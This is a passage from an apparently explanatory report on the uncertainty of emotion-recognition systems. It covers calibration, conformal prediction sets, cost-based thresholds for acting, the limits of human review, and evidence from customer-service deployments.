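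P(votes) = [N! / (n₁! × … × n_K!)] × [Γ(S) / Γ(N + S)] × ∏ [Γ(n_k + α_k) / Γ(α_k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ∏ is the product of the last term over all emotions. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' votes as probable as possible.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three emotions and votes of 1, 2 and 7. A model could predict these shares with α values of 1, 2 and 7 or of 10, 20 and 70. A method that compares only shares would score both predictions equally. The formula gives the votes a probability of 5.6% under the first and 10.8% under the second, so a model scores better for being confident when its predicted shares are right. If the votes had been 7, 2 and 1, both predictions would be badly wrong, but the more confident one would give those votes a probability nearly 60 times lower. The model therefore learns to raise S only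 for the kinds of clips whose votes it can predict well.

The table compares the four existing systems with two versions of the researchers' own system. In the usual test, the same actors and films can appear in both the training and test data, so the researchers also ran tests without this overlap.

| System | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, new actors | Accuracy, new films | Calibration error, usual test | Calibration error, new films |
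|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2D | 76.0% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 0.137 | 0.161 |
| MAE-DFER | 74.4% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 0.121 | 0.146 |
| DFER-CLIP | 71.3% | 68.9% | 67.4% | 0.094 | 0.118 |
| M3DFEL | 69.3% | 66.8% | 65.3% | 0.158 | 0.182 |
| Own model, vote shares | 71.6% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| Own model, vote counts | 71.8% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 0.036 | 0.046 |

Training on counts instead of shares cut the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.036 and barely changed accuracy. Every system lost two to five percentage points of accuracy when tested on actors or films that were not in its training data, so overlap between training and test data had inflated the usual scores.

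The model also predicts how much annotators will disagree about a clip. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with actual disagreement. The abstention rule combines them with three other warning signs: a low S, poor picture quality, and predictions that change between different parts of the clip. The researchers weighted each sign using past errors. Predicted disagreement alone need not trigger abstention, because the model can report a mixture of emotions when the clip is clear but the emotion is ambiguous.

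This rule reduces errors modestly. When the model labelled 90% of clips, 22.9% of its labels were wrong, compared with 24.5% under a rule based on the top score alone. When it labelled 80%, the figures were 19.4% and 21.5%. S2D, which is more accurate but poorly calibrated, had almost the same area under its risk-coverage curve (0.110, against 0.108 for the new model). The new model's main advantage is that its confidence percentages better match how often it is right.

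The model's confidence scores are less reliable on new data. On another video collection, without further training, the model was right about only 40% of clips and its calibration error rose to 0.148. On clips showing four emotions that were missing from its list, it abstained 41% of the time, compared with 14% for familiar emotions. Its answers to the other 59% of the unfamiliar clips were all wrong, because the correct emotion was not an option.

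### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, such as "anger or sadness". *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies it to speech. Suppose a company wants the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time, and has 99 labelled calls that were not used in training.

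1. For each call, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct emotion from 1. A high result means that the model found the correct answer unlikely.
2. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For each new call, it includes every emotion with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the model gives a new caller 60% anger, 25% sadness, 10% neutral and 5% fear, the set contains anger and sadness. The guarantee is that

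P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 90%

The coverage guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. A set of all eight emotions always contains the correct label but gives the company no information, so a buyer should ask for the average set size as well as the coverage.

The 90% is an average over callers, so coverage could be 95% for the four-fifths who are under 65 and only 70% for the rest. The guarantee also requires new calls to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. If the company changes its microphones or expands to another country, the guarantee no longer holds, and no one could tell this from the sets alone.

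The "correct label" is also just the label the company used in step 1. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied pictures of skin conditions that experts often disagreed about. They used combined labels to build sets with 72% coverage, but the sets covered the experts' individual opinions about 10 percentage points less often. Sampling from the individual opinions during calibration closed the gap. Majority labels for emotion would have the same problem.

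Some systems use the size of the set without the guarantee. *EmoRouter* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first analyses only a speaker's words. It adds the sound, and then the video, only if the set still contains more than one emotion. This cut processing time by 68% to 95% while matching or improving on the results from using all three inputs every time. The researchers acknowledge that the system has no formal guarantee because they tuned it on its calibration data. It also gives an answer when the set is empty, meaning that no emotion was probable enough to include. A cautious deployer should treat an empty set as a reason to abstain.

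### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy on several sets of general questions. But the models' confidence, which averaged 88%, did not vary enough with difficulty. On one set of easy questions, the models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time, while on some harder tasks they were overconfident.

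AI models find it harder to judge specific emotions, such as anger or fear, than to judge whether a feeling is positive or negative. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, showed models photographs and artworks and asked which emotion each conveyed. GPT-5's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 28 percentage points for emotion categories and 3 for positive versus negative sentiment. It got 43% of the categories and 81% of the sentiments right. A deployer that has checked a model's confidence on sentiment therefore can't assume that its confidence will be reliable for anger or fear.

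Wu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to output its confidence. The reward was the logarithm of the model's confidence when its answer was right, and the logarithm of 1 minus its confidence when its answer was wrong. A wrong answer lowered the reward by 4.6 at 99% confidence but by only 0.9 at 60%, so training strongly discouraged false certainty. The model's calibration error on emotion categories was 14 points, half of GPT-5's. But it was only about as good as GPT-5 at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.69), so its confidence would be little better for choosing which cases to hand to a person.

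A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal probabilities. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) gave open models 4,731 short scenarios and asked whether the main character felt each of eight emotions. The models' average probability for their yes-or-no answers was between 92% and almost 100%, but they were right only 71% to 84% of the time. When the models were asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, some of their ratings seemed too low. Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was equivalent to 47%, although it was right 84% of the time.

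The instructions may have caused some of these low confidence ratings. They defined 1 as almost no clues about the emotion and 5 as an explicit statement of it, so a model that correctly answered "no" to disgust because nothing suggested disgust could reasonably have chosen 1. A prompt that asks a model for its confidence should make clear that this means the chance that its answer is right.

### Whether language models know when people will disagree

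Some developers use language models in place of human annotators. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this preserves the disagreement among annotators by comparing the spread of the models' answers with the spread of human answers. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models each labelled every text 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness, giving 640,000 answers in total.

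On 2,000 GoEmotions comments, the rank correlation between human and model entropy was only 0.20 to 0.24, so a model's answers were not much more varied on comments that divided people than on comments they agreed on. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 0.47, but it had the advantage of training on labelled GoEmotions comments, which reflect how these particular annotators used the labels. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the measure of human disagreement is rough, which limits how high any correlation could be.

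The language models did best on emotions that people name outright. They followed human answers fairly well for gratitude, where a comment often contains "thanks", and very poorly for nervousness and realisation. Three of the four reported disapproval far too often. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, came closest to the human distributions overall, but mainly because it often chose "neutral", which avoided large errors. Statistical corrections reduced the gap between human and model distributions by at most 14%.

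Larger models, or models given examples or more detailed instructions, might do better, but Inoshita and colleagues did not test them. Until someone does, a developer should not treat 40 answers from one language model as a substitute for a panel of people, because people may disagree about a comment even when the model gives the same answer 40 times.

### Confidence about the wrong thing

Suppose ten annotators watch a video of the angry shop assistant who keeps smiling, and all of them vote for happiness. Five separately trained models agree, so the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both close to zero. A model trained on the distribution of votes correctly predicts that they will be unanimous, and the conformal set contains only happiness. The system is well calibrated to observers' votes but wrong about what the assistant feels.

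None of these methods can detect this error if the developer uses observers' votes for both training and calibration, because the calculation never includes the assistant's own report. More annotators would only make the estimate of perceived emotion more precise.

In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that a system's high confidence is no evidence that it has found what an emotion means to the person, and that the person should have the final say. The technical argument is narrower. It defines the meaning of an emotion as the distribution of labels that observers would give, and holds that a handful of annotators can't determine that distribution for a single case. The conclusion about the person's authority also depends on an ethical premise, that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative if the system can't recover what it claims to measure.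 Someone who rejects that premise still has to explain how observers' labels for a smile could reveal that the person smiling is angry.

Developers could calibrate a system to what people feel by using their own reports as the labels. The formulas would stay the same, but the confidence would probably be much lower, because a single face is weak evidence of what a person feels. A system that reported this lower confidence and abstained whenever it fell below 80% would probably answer rarely.

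## When an estimate is good enough to act on

Suppose 1,000 people call a company, and 50 of them are angry. The company's software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the angry callers and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it also flags 95 of the 950 callers who aren't angry. Of the 135 callers it flags, only 40, or about 30%, are angry.

That share depends on how common anger is, even if the software stays the same:

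| Angry callers per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known breast cancer screening example with the same percentages as the third row. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but many people, including physicians, give the test's sensitivity when asked for this probability. A supervisor who hears that the software "catches 80% of angry callers" could similarly assume that each flagged caller is 80% likely to be angry.

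The problem is worse for rare states. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If software with the error rates above screened a million users, it would correctly flag 1,200 people and wrongly flag 99,850. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.9% for half its alarms to be correct. These error rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

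### A threshold based on costs

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a caller is angry, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the company pays F only if the caller isn't angry. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM

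which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a senior agent's time, and a miss is four times as bad because an angry customer may leave. The company should then act on an alarm only if the chance that the caller is angry is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If 50 in every 1,000 callers are angry, the chance after an alarm is 30%, so the company should act. If only 10 in every 1,000 are angry, the chance is 7%, and it should not.

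Comparing total costs gives the same result. In the first case, acting on every alarm costs 135 (95 for the false alarms and 40 for the ten misses), while having no software costs 200. In the second case, the software costs 107 and having none costs 40.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derives a more general version, in which each of the four possible outcomes has its own value. The loss from a miss is then the difference in value between helping an angry caller and not helping. If transferring angry callers to a senior agent calms only half of them, that loss is 2 instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 33%. The company should then ignore even the 30% alarms. A company that has never tested whether its response helps can't set a sensible threshold, however good its software is.

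### Chow's reject rule

The company could also pay someone to review uncertain calls. Suppose a review costs 0.5 and, for now, that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

- leaving the caller alone: 4p
- reviewing the call: 0.5
- acting without review: 1 − p

The company should leave the caller alone when p is below 0.125, review the call when p is between 0.125 and 0.5, and act when p is above 0.5, because each option costs the least in its range. A review that cost more than 0.8 would never be worthwhile. At p = 0.2, acting and leaving the caller alone each cost 0.8, and at any other p one of them costs less.

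Handing over uncertain cases is a form of Chow's reject rule, published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the standard version for two categories, in which either kind of error carries a penalty of 1. If handing over a case carries a penalty of 0.2, the system answers "angry" when the estimated probability of anger is above 80%, answers "not angry" when it is below 20%, and hands over the cases in between. An inaccurate estimate changes the action only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold, since 88% and 96% both lead to "angry", so calibration matters most near the thresholds.

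The rule does need calibrated probabilities there. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates, as they usually are. Suppose an overconfident system gives a 55% probability of anger for each caller in a group of whom only 15% are angry. The company would act on all of these estimates without review, at an average cost of 0.85 per caller, when a review would cost 0.5.

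Before acting on an estimate, a deployer also needs agreement on how bad a wrong estimate is compared with no estimate. Wang and colleagues call the abstention rule in their facial expression system "Chow-style" because it learns the risk of error from past mistakes and doesn't use a stated penalty for abstaining. That is enough to compare systems on a benchmark, but a deployer that adopted the rule unchanged would accept a trade-off between errors and abstentions that nobody had chosen.

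It also matters who decides how bad each kind of error is. In Horvitz's example, LookOut, an assistant that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails, users could set these values or the thresholds for acting themselves. The person who suffered the unwanted interruptions therefore decided how bad they were. In a call centre, the company decides, although some of the harm falls on the customer. If the company counts only the staff time lost to a false alarm, its threshold will be too low.

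### Mistakes that are easy or hard to undo

A false alarm does little harm if the person can correct it at once, and much more if it leads to a lasting decision. The table ranks six actions by how hard they are to undo. The harm values are invented for illustration, and a miss is set at 4 for every action.

| Action | Result of a false alarm | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | An unnecessary question | 0.1 | 2% |
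| Soften the tone | Unwanted sympathy | 0.25 | 6% |
| Alert staff | Wasted time and a prejudiced listener | 1 | 20% |
| Change the service | A transfer, a delay or a different offer | 2 | 33% |
| Record a score | A label that others may use later | 8 | 67% |
| Make a decision about the person | A lost job, treatment or school place | 40 | 91% |

A 30% chance of anger justifies the first three actions but not the others. Recording a score can do more harm than changing the service because the score can reach other departments long after the call, and the person may never learn of it or be able to contest it. Deleting the score when the call ends would reduce that harm.

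Few systems could support a claim that someone is 91% likely to feel angry, and even a correct reading may not justify a decision. Whether an employer should dismiss someone depends on what that person did, and an angry employee may have done nothing wrong.

Horvitz recommends "doing less" when a system is uncertain, because a smaller action done correctly saves the user from undoing a bigger one. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. Call-centre software could likewise report only that a customer seems unhappy.

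OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a graded response to possible self-harm, a risk that software has to infer from signs as uncertain as those of emotion. Adults can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and the contact receives a short message, without any transcript, only if the staff agree that the concern is serious. OpenAI acknowledges that the message may not match what the user is experiencing. Since the message can't be taken back, there is good reason to review the case before sending it.

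### How much a human reviewer helps

Reviewers make mistakes, which quickly reduce the value of review. If the reviewer in the earlier example is wrong about 10% of angry callers and 10% of other callers, the range in which review is worthwhile shrinks from 0.125–0.5 to about 0.16–0.31. If both error rates are 20%, no such range remains, and the company would do better to skip the review and either act or do nothing.

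Such error rates are realistic. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable. If each reply had one correct rating, the average clinician must have been wrong about at least one in eight replies. Judging what a stranger feels is unlikely to be easier.

A reviewer who sees the software's answer may copy its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If a reviewer accepts every alarm, the review takes time without correcting any errors.

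*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows that a neural network can exaggerate a bias in the answers it is trained on. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on answers that were correct apart from the same small bias, the bias didn't grow. Emotion labels are often inconsistent, so developers should check for this effect.

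New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% when they saw another person's answer. Much of the difference came from the label "AI". People switched in 32% of disagreements when the researchers labelled human answers as an AI's, and in 17% when they labelled the AI's answers as a person's.

Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the network was slightly more accurate than the people who had trained it (66% versus 63%). More worryingly, participants' own first answers changed. They called 50% of the sets sad before working with the AI and 61% by the last block of trials, even though they answered before seeing the AI's response on each trial. The task was artificial, with very brief glimpses of computer-blended faces, and a reviewer who can listen to a whole call might be harder to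 influence.

An emotion score can also change how people interpret a person's behaviour. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022) showed viewers videos alongside scores deliberately made too positive or too negative. The scores changed viewers' impressions of the person's words and actions as well as the person's emotions. A supervisor who sees "angry" on the screen may therefore hear an ordinary complaint as rude, and take the rudeness as confirmation that the score is right.

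Reviewers may not notice that the software is influencing them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, a task with several plausible answers. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The model then scored higher when it was tested against their labels. A company that calculates accuracy from alarms its own staff have confirmed will overestimate it in the same way.

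Training data with too many examples of a rare state can mislead reviewers further. Von Felten's team had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from an AI. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, people found it harder to judge when to rely on the AI and paid less attention to how rare dengue is. Developers often add extra angry calls to their training data, so call-centre staff could come to expect more anger than there is.

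A company can measure over-reliance by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's label. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that this won't stop reviewers' judgements from gradually drifting towards the software's, so some calls should go to people who never see its labels.

Even an independent reviewer hears or sees only the same voice or face that the software analyses. A person can notice that a loud caller is standing beside a road, or that "great" was sarcastic, but can't tell from a shop assistant's smile that they are angry. Review also does little for ambiguous expressions. If ten annotators have split 5-5 over a face, a reviewer only adds an eleventh opinion. Inoshita and Ueno's proposed rule doesn't send faces for review just because they are ambiguous.

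### Many readings of one person

If a company has recorded a customer 100 times, averaging the scores reduces random errors, such as those caused by a noisy line on one day. The average may still be unreliable, because it keeps any error that occurs every time.

Suppose a calm man with low eyebrows has a true anger level of 10 on a scale of 100. The software's estimates of his anger are 30 points too high on average, with a random error of about 20 points. A single estimate will typically fall between 20 and 60. The average of 100 estimates will typically fall between 38 and 42, because averaging divides the random error by the square root of 100. That average is precise but still about 30 points too high, because the man's eyebrows are low in every picture. Averaging works over an audience because differences between people cancel out.

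Consistent errors also do more harm than random ones to the people who see the scores. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right and saw the answers of three algorithms. One was accurate, one was always too high, and one was randomly wrong by the same average amount as the second. The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates. The one that was always too high made their estimates too high, but the randomly wrong one did not.

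A false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the errors keep affecting the same people. A rate of 10% could mean that the software misreads every customer on one call in ten, or that it misreads the same tenth of customers on every call. Testers need several recordings of each person to find out which. If the error is constant for each person, the software may do better by measuring changes from that person's usual score, because the subtraction cancels the error. But if someone was angry during the first few calls, the software would treat anger as their baseline.

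### Models with no visible score

Conversational models can respond to a user's emotion without producing a probability to compare with a threshold. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) show one consequence in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer, then asked them factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, softening the tone may do more harm than the table above suggests if the sympathetic answer is also more likely to be wrong.

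Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, had people praise, blame or get angry at GPT-4o while asking it to improve a public statement. Raters who didn't know which message had produced each answer scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.7 after praise, 3.5 after anger and 2.8 after neutral messages. The emotional tone may also have changed the model's advice on an ethical dilemma, but this evidence is weak because the overall differences narrowly missed statistical significance and the paper's abstract and results section disagree about which emotion had which effect.

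Developers can look for emotional information inside a model. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could detect the emotion in a user's message from a model's internal activity, even after the model had generated hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) in reply. But the model may not use everything a classifier can detect, and the classifier's output isn't necessarily a calibrated probability.

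Some products make distinct decisions that users can't see. In 2025, OpenAI began rerouting sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries improved the model's responses to risks that emerged gradually. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A mistaken note could affect how the model interprets several later conversations.

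Testers can still weigh the harm from errors by measuring a model's behaviour. They can give the model the same request in a neutral and a distressed version, and count how often it changes its response when it shouldn't (false alarms) and fails to change it when it should (misses). The deployer can then put a figure on the harm each kind of error does. Testers should also check whether the facts in the answer have changed.

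### Asking the person first

The system can avoid many of these difficulties by asking the person, who knows more about their own feelings than any observer and can correct a misreading before it has consequences. Horvitz treats asking as a third option between doing nothing and acting, with two thresholds like those for human review. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unnecessary action, but asking slightly delays help for someone who wants it.

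It is often best to ask people what they want. "Would you like to speak to someone?" is easier to answer than "Are you angry?", and a customer can say yes without discussing their feelings. The company can also offer this to everyone, which would help the 10 angry callers the software missed. It might then find it doesn't need emotion recognition.

The main argument for software is that it saves time. If a question takes 10 seconds, asking all 1,000 callers takes nearly three hours, while asking only the 135 flagged callers takes about 23 minutes. A company can save most of that time without software by giving callers a button or phrase to use when they want help. LookOut had an icon for this purpose, and when a user ignored a question from LookOut, the system apologised and disappeared.

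Candour is a harder problem, since an employee or a pupil may have reasons to say that everything is fine. A denial shouldn't settle the matter if someone may be in danger, but if only an offer of help is at stake, the system can accept the denial, because a person who is upset may still prefer to be left alone.

In an emergency, there may be no time to ask the person, or they may be unable to answer. A miss could then do so much harm that even a small probability can justify a mild action. In the earlier example of a million users, the software raised about 83 false alarms for each correct one. Showing a helpline number to everyone it flagged would still be worthwhile if failing to show it to someone at risk were more than 83 times as bad as showing it to someone who didn't need it. The same calculation wouldn't justify sending the police, because a false alarm would do far more harm.

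Asking people in advance, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, lets them decide while they are calm. But the feature protects only those who have signed up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour, which could be too slow for someone in immediate danger. So ChatGPT also directs people to crisis lines and emergency services during the conversation.

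## Emotion recognition in customer service

Suppose a customer phones a broadband company because an engineer has missed two appointments. The company's software separates the two speakers, transcribes the call, scores the words and tone, and passes the scores to an employee or another program.

### One call through the system

Separating the speakers is easy if the phone system records the customer and the agent on different channels. If both are on one track, the software has to tell them apart by voice, which is hardest when they talk over each other. *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) lists overlapping speech and background noise among the conditions that make emotion detection less accurate. People tend to interrupt each other in arguments, so this step is likely to fail on the angriest calls. If the software attributes a customer's insult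 to the agent, the company may blame the agent for it.

The software then converts the speech to text. Deloitte's TrueVoice, which National Australia Bank used on calls about deferring loans, transcribes calls and analyses their sentiment, according to iTnews' *NAB runs loan deferral calls through speech analytics*.

Next, the software scores each turn and usually combines the results into a score for the whole call. If the broadband customer starts furious and ends calm, an average makes the call look mildly unpleasant, while the last minute alone makes it look like a success. A manager who wants to know how well the agent did needs the change from the start of the call to the end.

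During the call, the score can trigger a prompt to the agent, such as advice to slow down, or a transfer to someone else. Afterwards, a manager can use it to grade the agent. Microsoft's routing, Amazon's alerts and Webex's scores for supervisors are examples of these uses. DATAMARK, which runs call centres for other businesses, describes live prompts in *When Customer Emotions Cost Millions*. A fuel company hired it to provide emotion detection so that agents could adjust their approach before a call escalated. DATAMARK promises "a real-time emotional roadmap for every conversation", but it is describing a product it sells.

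Grading is part of what the industry calls quality assurance. *Introducing Microsoft Contact Center Intelligence* (Mazandarany, 2026) presents quality assurance as one component of a product that Microsoft launched in October for existing call centres. Such products need not score emotion. When they do, EU law restricts emotion recognition far more tightly for employees than for customers. But a manager can also judge an employee by the customer's emotion. The broadband customer was angry before anyone answered, but a low score for the call may still count against the agent.

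### Evidence from real customers

Many studies that mention call centres did not use call-centre recordings. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a review of speech emotion research, lists several papers that gave call screening as a motivation but used recordings of actors.

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, tested several frustration detectors on a week of real conversations with their company's automated assistant, which books appointments and transfers callers. Three of the company's experts labelled 555 conversations, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.48), and then resolved their disagreements. The published error rates imply that users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations.

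| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Frustrated conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, in use at the time | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Classifier trained on signs of a failing dialogue | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, instructions and two examples | 92% | 66% |

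The keyword list contained swear words, insults and openly negative terms. It caught one or two of roughly 186 frustrated conversations, because most of these users never said anything rude. In one example, a user says they can only come after 6 p.m. because of work, and the assistant ignores this and offers the next free slot.

The sentiment model seems better because it flagged 92% of frustrated conversations, but when it processed whole conversations, it also flagged 89% of those that were not frustrated. The assistant's apologies contributed to these false alarms because the model treated "I'm sorry" as negative regardless of who said it.

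GPT-4o did much better with a prompt that described repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long, unresolved exchanges. It may have detected conversations that were going wrong more than it detected a feeling, but a company would want to repair those conversations anyway. On a calmer service, where users were frustrated in 5% of conversations, the same error rates would mean that only about 23% of its alarms were correct. It also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns. All the researchers worked for the company that sells the assistant.

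Customers who sound unhappy may still be satisfied. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) examined 70,450 written support conversations from an online fundraising platform. When sentiment analysis flagged a customer as negative, it was right less than a third of the time. Someone who writes in distress about a lost donation may be delighted when it turns up ten minutes later. The researchers also had a model estimate each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5 and record whether the customer had reported a concrete problem, which a company can check more easily than a feeling. *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021) also used satisfaction labels instead of named emotions, with customer service experts labelling real phone calls.

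Observers have trouble identifying what customers feel even when they have the full text. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 simulated support chats from 179 people who believed they were writing to a bot. Human operators wrote the replies and steered some of the chats towards a bad ending. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first chat. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement among three outside annotators was 0.61, but their agreement with the participants was only 0.21. Some of the gap came from politeness. Of the messages that either side labelled as grateful, 56% were given that label only by the annotator, presumably because people write "thanks" without feeling much gratitude.

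Even with these provocations, anger and annoyance made up only 7.2% and 7.6% of the emotion labels. Both are probably rarer in ordinary support chats.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) used self-reports from ChatGPT users as labels and found that their dissatisfaction was detectable "to some extent" from their next message. A change from the user's earlier behaviour or style seemed to be a useful clue, which is a reason to compare customers' messages with their own earlier ones.

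On the phone, many answers are too short to contain such clues. Michael and colleagues found that about 59% of patients' turns in calls with an automated clinical agent were one or two words long, compared with 13% of turns in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. When told to listen for tone, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 23 of 39 frustrated one-word replies but also flagged 77 of the 278 that were not frustrated. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 4 of the 39, so an updated model can be worse at detecting tone.

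### What misreadings do to callers and agents

A furious customer may speak slowly and politely because colleagues are listening or because rudeness has not worked before. Training labels can hide this kind of anger. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) used real calls to an emergency medical line and merged "hot anger", "cold anger", impatience and annoyance into one category. A system could score well on "anger" in such data mostly by recognising people who shout. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) added annoyed and impatient agents to the anger category, so a system trained on its data learns what an angry caller sounds like partly from employees. The paper acknowledged that including agents could introduce bias.

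If the software misses anger that a caller expresses politely, the caller stays in the ordinary queue and no supervisor hears about the problem. The agent may even get a good score for the call. In the simulated chats, the messages that participants labelled annoyed had a 15.4% overlap with those that annotators labelled annoyed, and almost as much overlap (11.7%) with those that annotators labelled neutral.

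When software misreads sarcasm, the company's response can be worse than none. If a broadband customer says "Brilliant, another day off work for nothing" and the software scores the remark as positive, a company following Amazon's sales advice might offer them a faster connection.

Phone lines carry a narrower range of frequencies than studio recordings, but this seems to have little effect on emotion recognition. Michael and colleagues processed acted speech to sound like a phone call, and one model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.2% while another's rose from 80.0% to 83.3%. They did not test dropouts or echo, which can remove words. Callers on a bad line may have to repeat themselves, and a detector that treats repetition as a sign of frustration may flag them. If the software then transfers the call, the caller has to start again with someone new.

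Accents can cause transcription errors. People speaking a second language may also pause to find a word or make a request more bluntly than they intend, and software that measures silence or looks for hostile phrasing can mistake this for anger. The caller may then be put in a queue for difficult customers. Agents who take many such calls would have lower average scores than their colleagues, which gives them a reason to hurry or avoid these callers. The emergency calls included regional and foreign accents and voices altered by colds, alcohol and medication, so they are a better model for a test set than studio recordings.

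People who are hard of hearing sometimes speak loudly, as do people calling from a noisy kitchen or building site. Software that treats loudness as a possible sign of anger, as Amazon's guidance does, could flag a calm but loud caller, or an agent who raises their voice so that the caller can hear. If the agent responds to the prompt by speaking more softly, the caller could find it even harder to hear. Neither Hernandez Caralt's team nor Michael's gives separate error rates for deaf callers, so a buyer would have to test for this itself. Agents can often find out why a caller is loud by asking whether the caller can hear them.

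### Whether prompts and transfers help

The case for these tools is that frustrated customers often hang up and don't come back. Detecting frustration early would let the company change its approach or bring in a more experienced agent while the customer is still on the line. The company could also move abusive callers away from an agent who has already dealt with several that day.

The value of emotion recognition depends on whether the response to it helps, so a fair test would measure what happens to the customer and the employee. *Half human, half machine* (2020) did this in a field study of 2,459 call-centre interactions, using software built to help employees manage customers' emotions. It measured immediate effects, so it can't show whether customers stay with the company.

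Employees may also disregard the software. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) reports that 13 employees at one call centre largely ignored their assistant's emotion classifier. The researchers did not check usage logs, so they could not determine how often the classifier's alerts appeared or whether ignoring them was a mistake.

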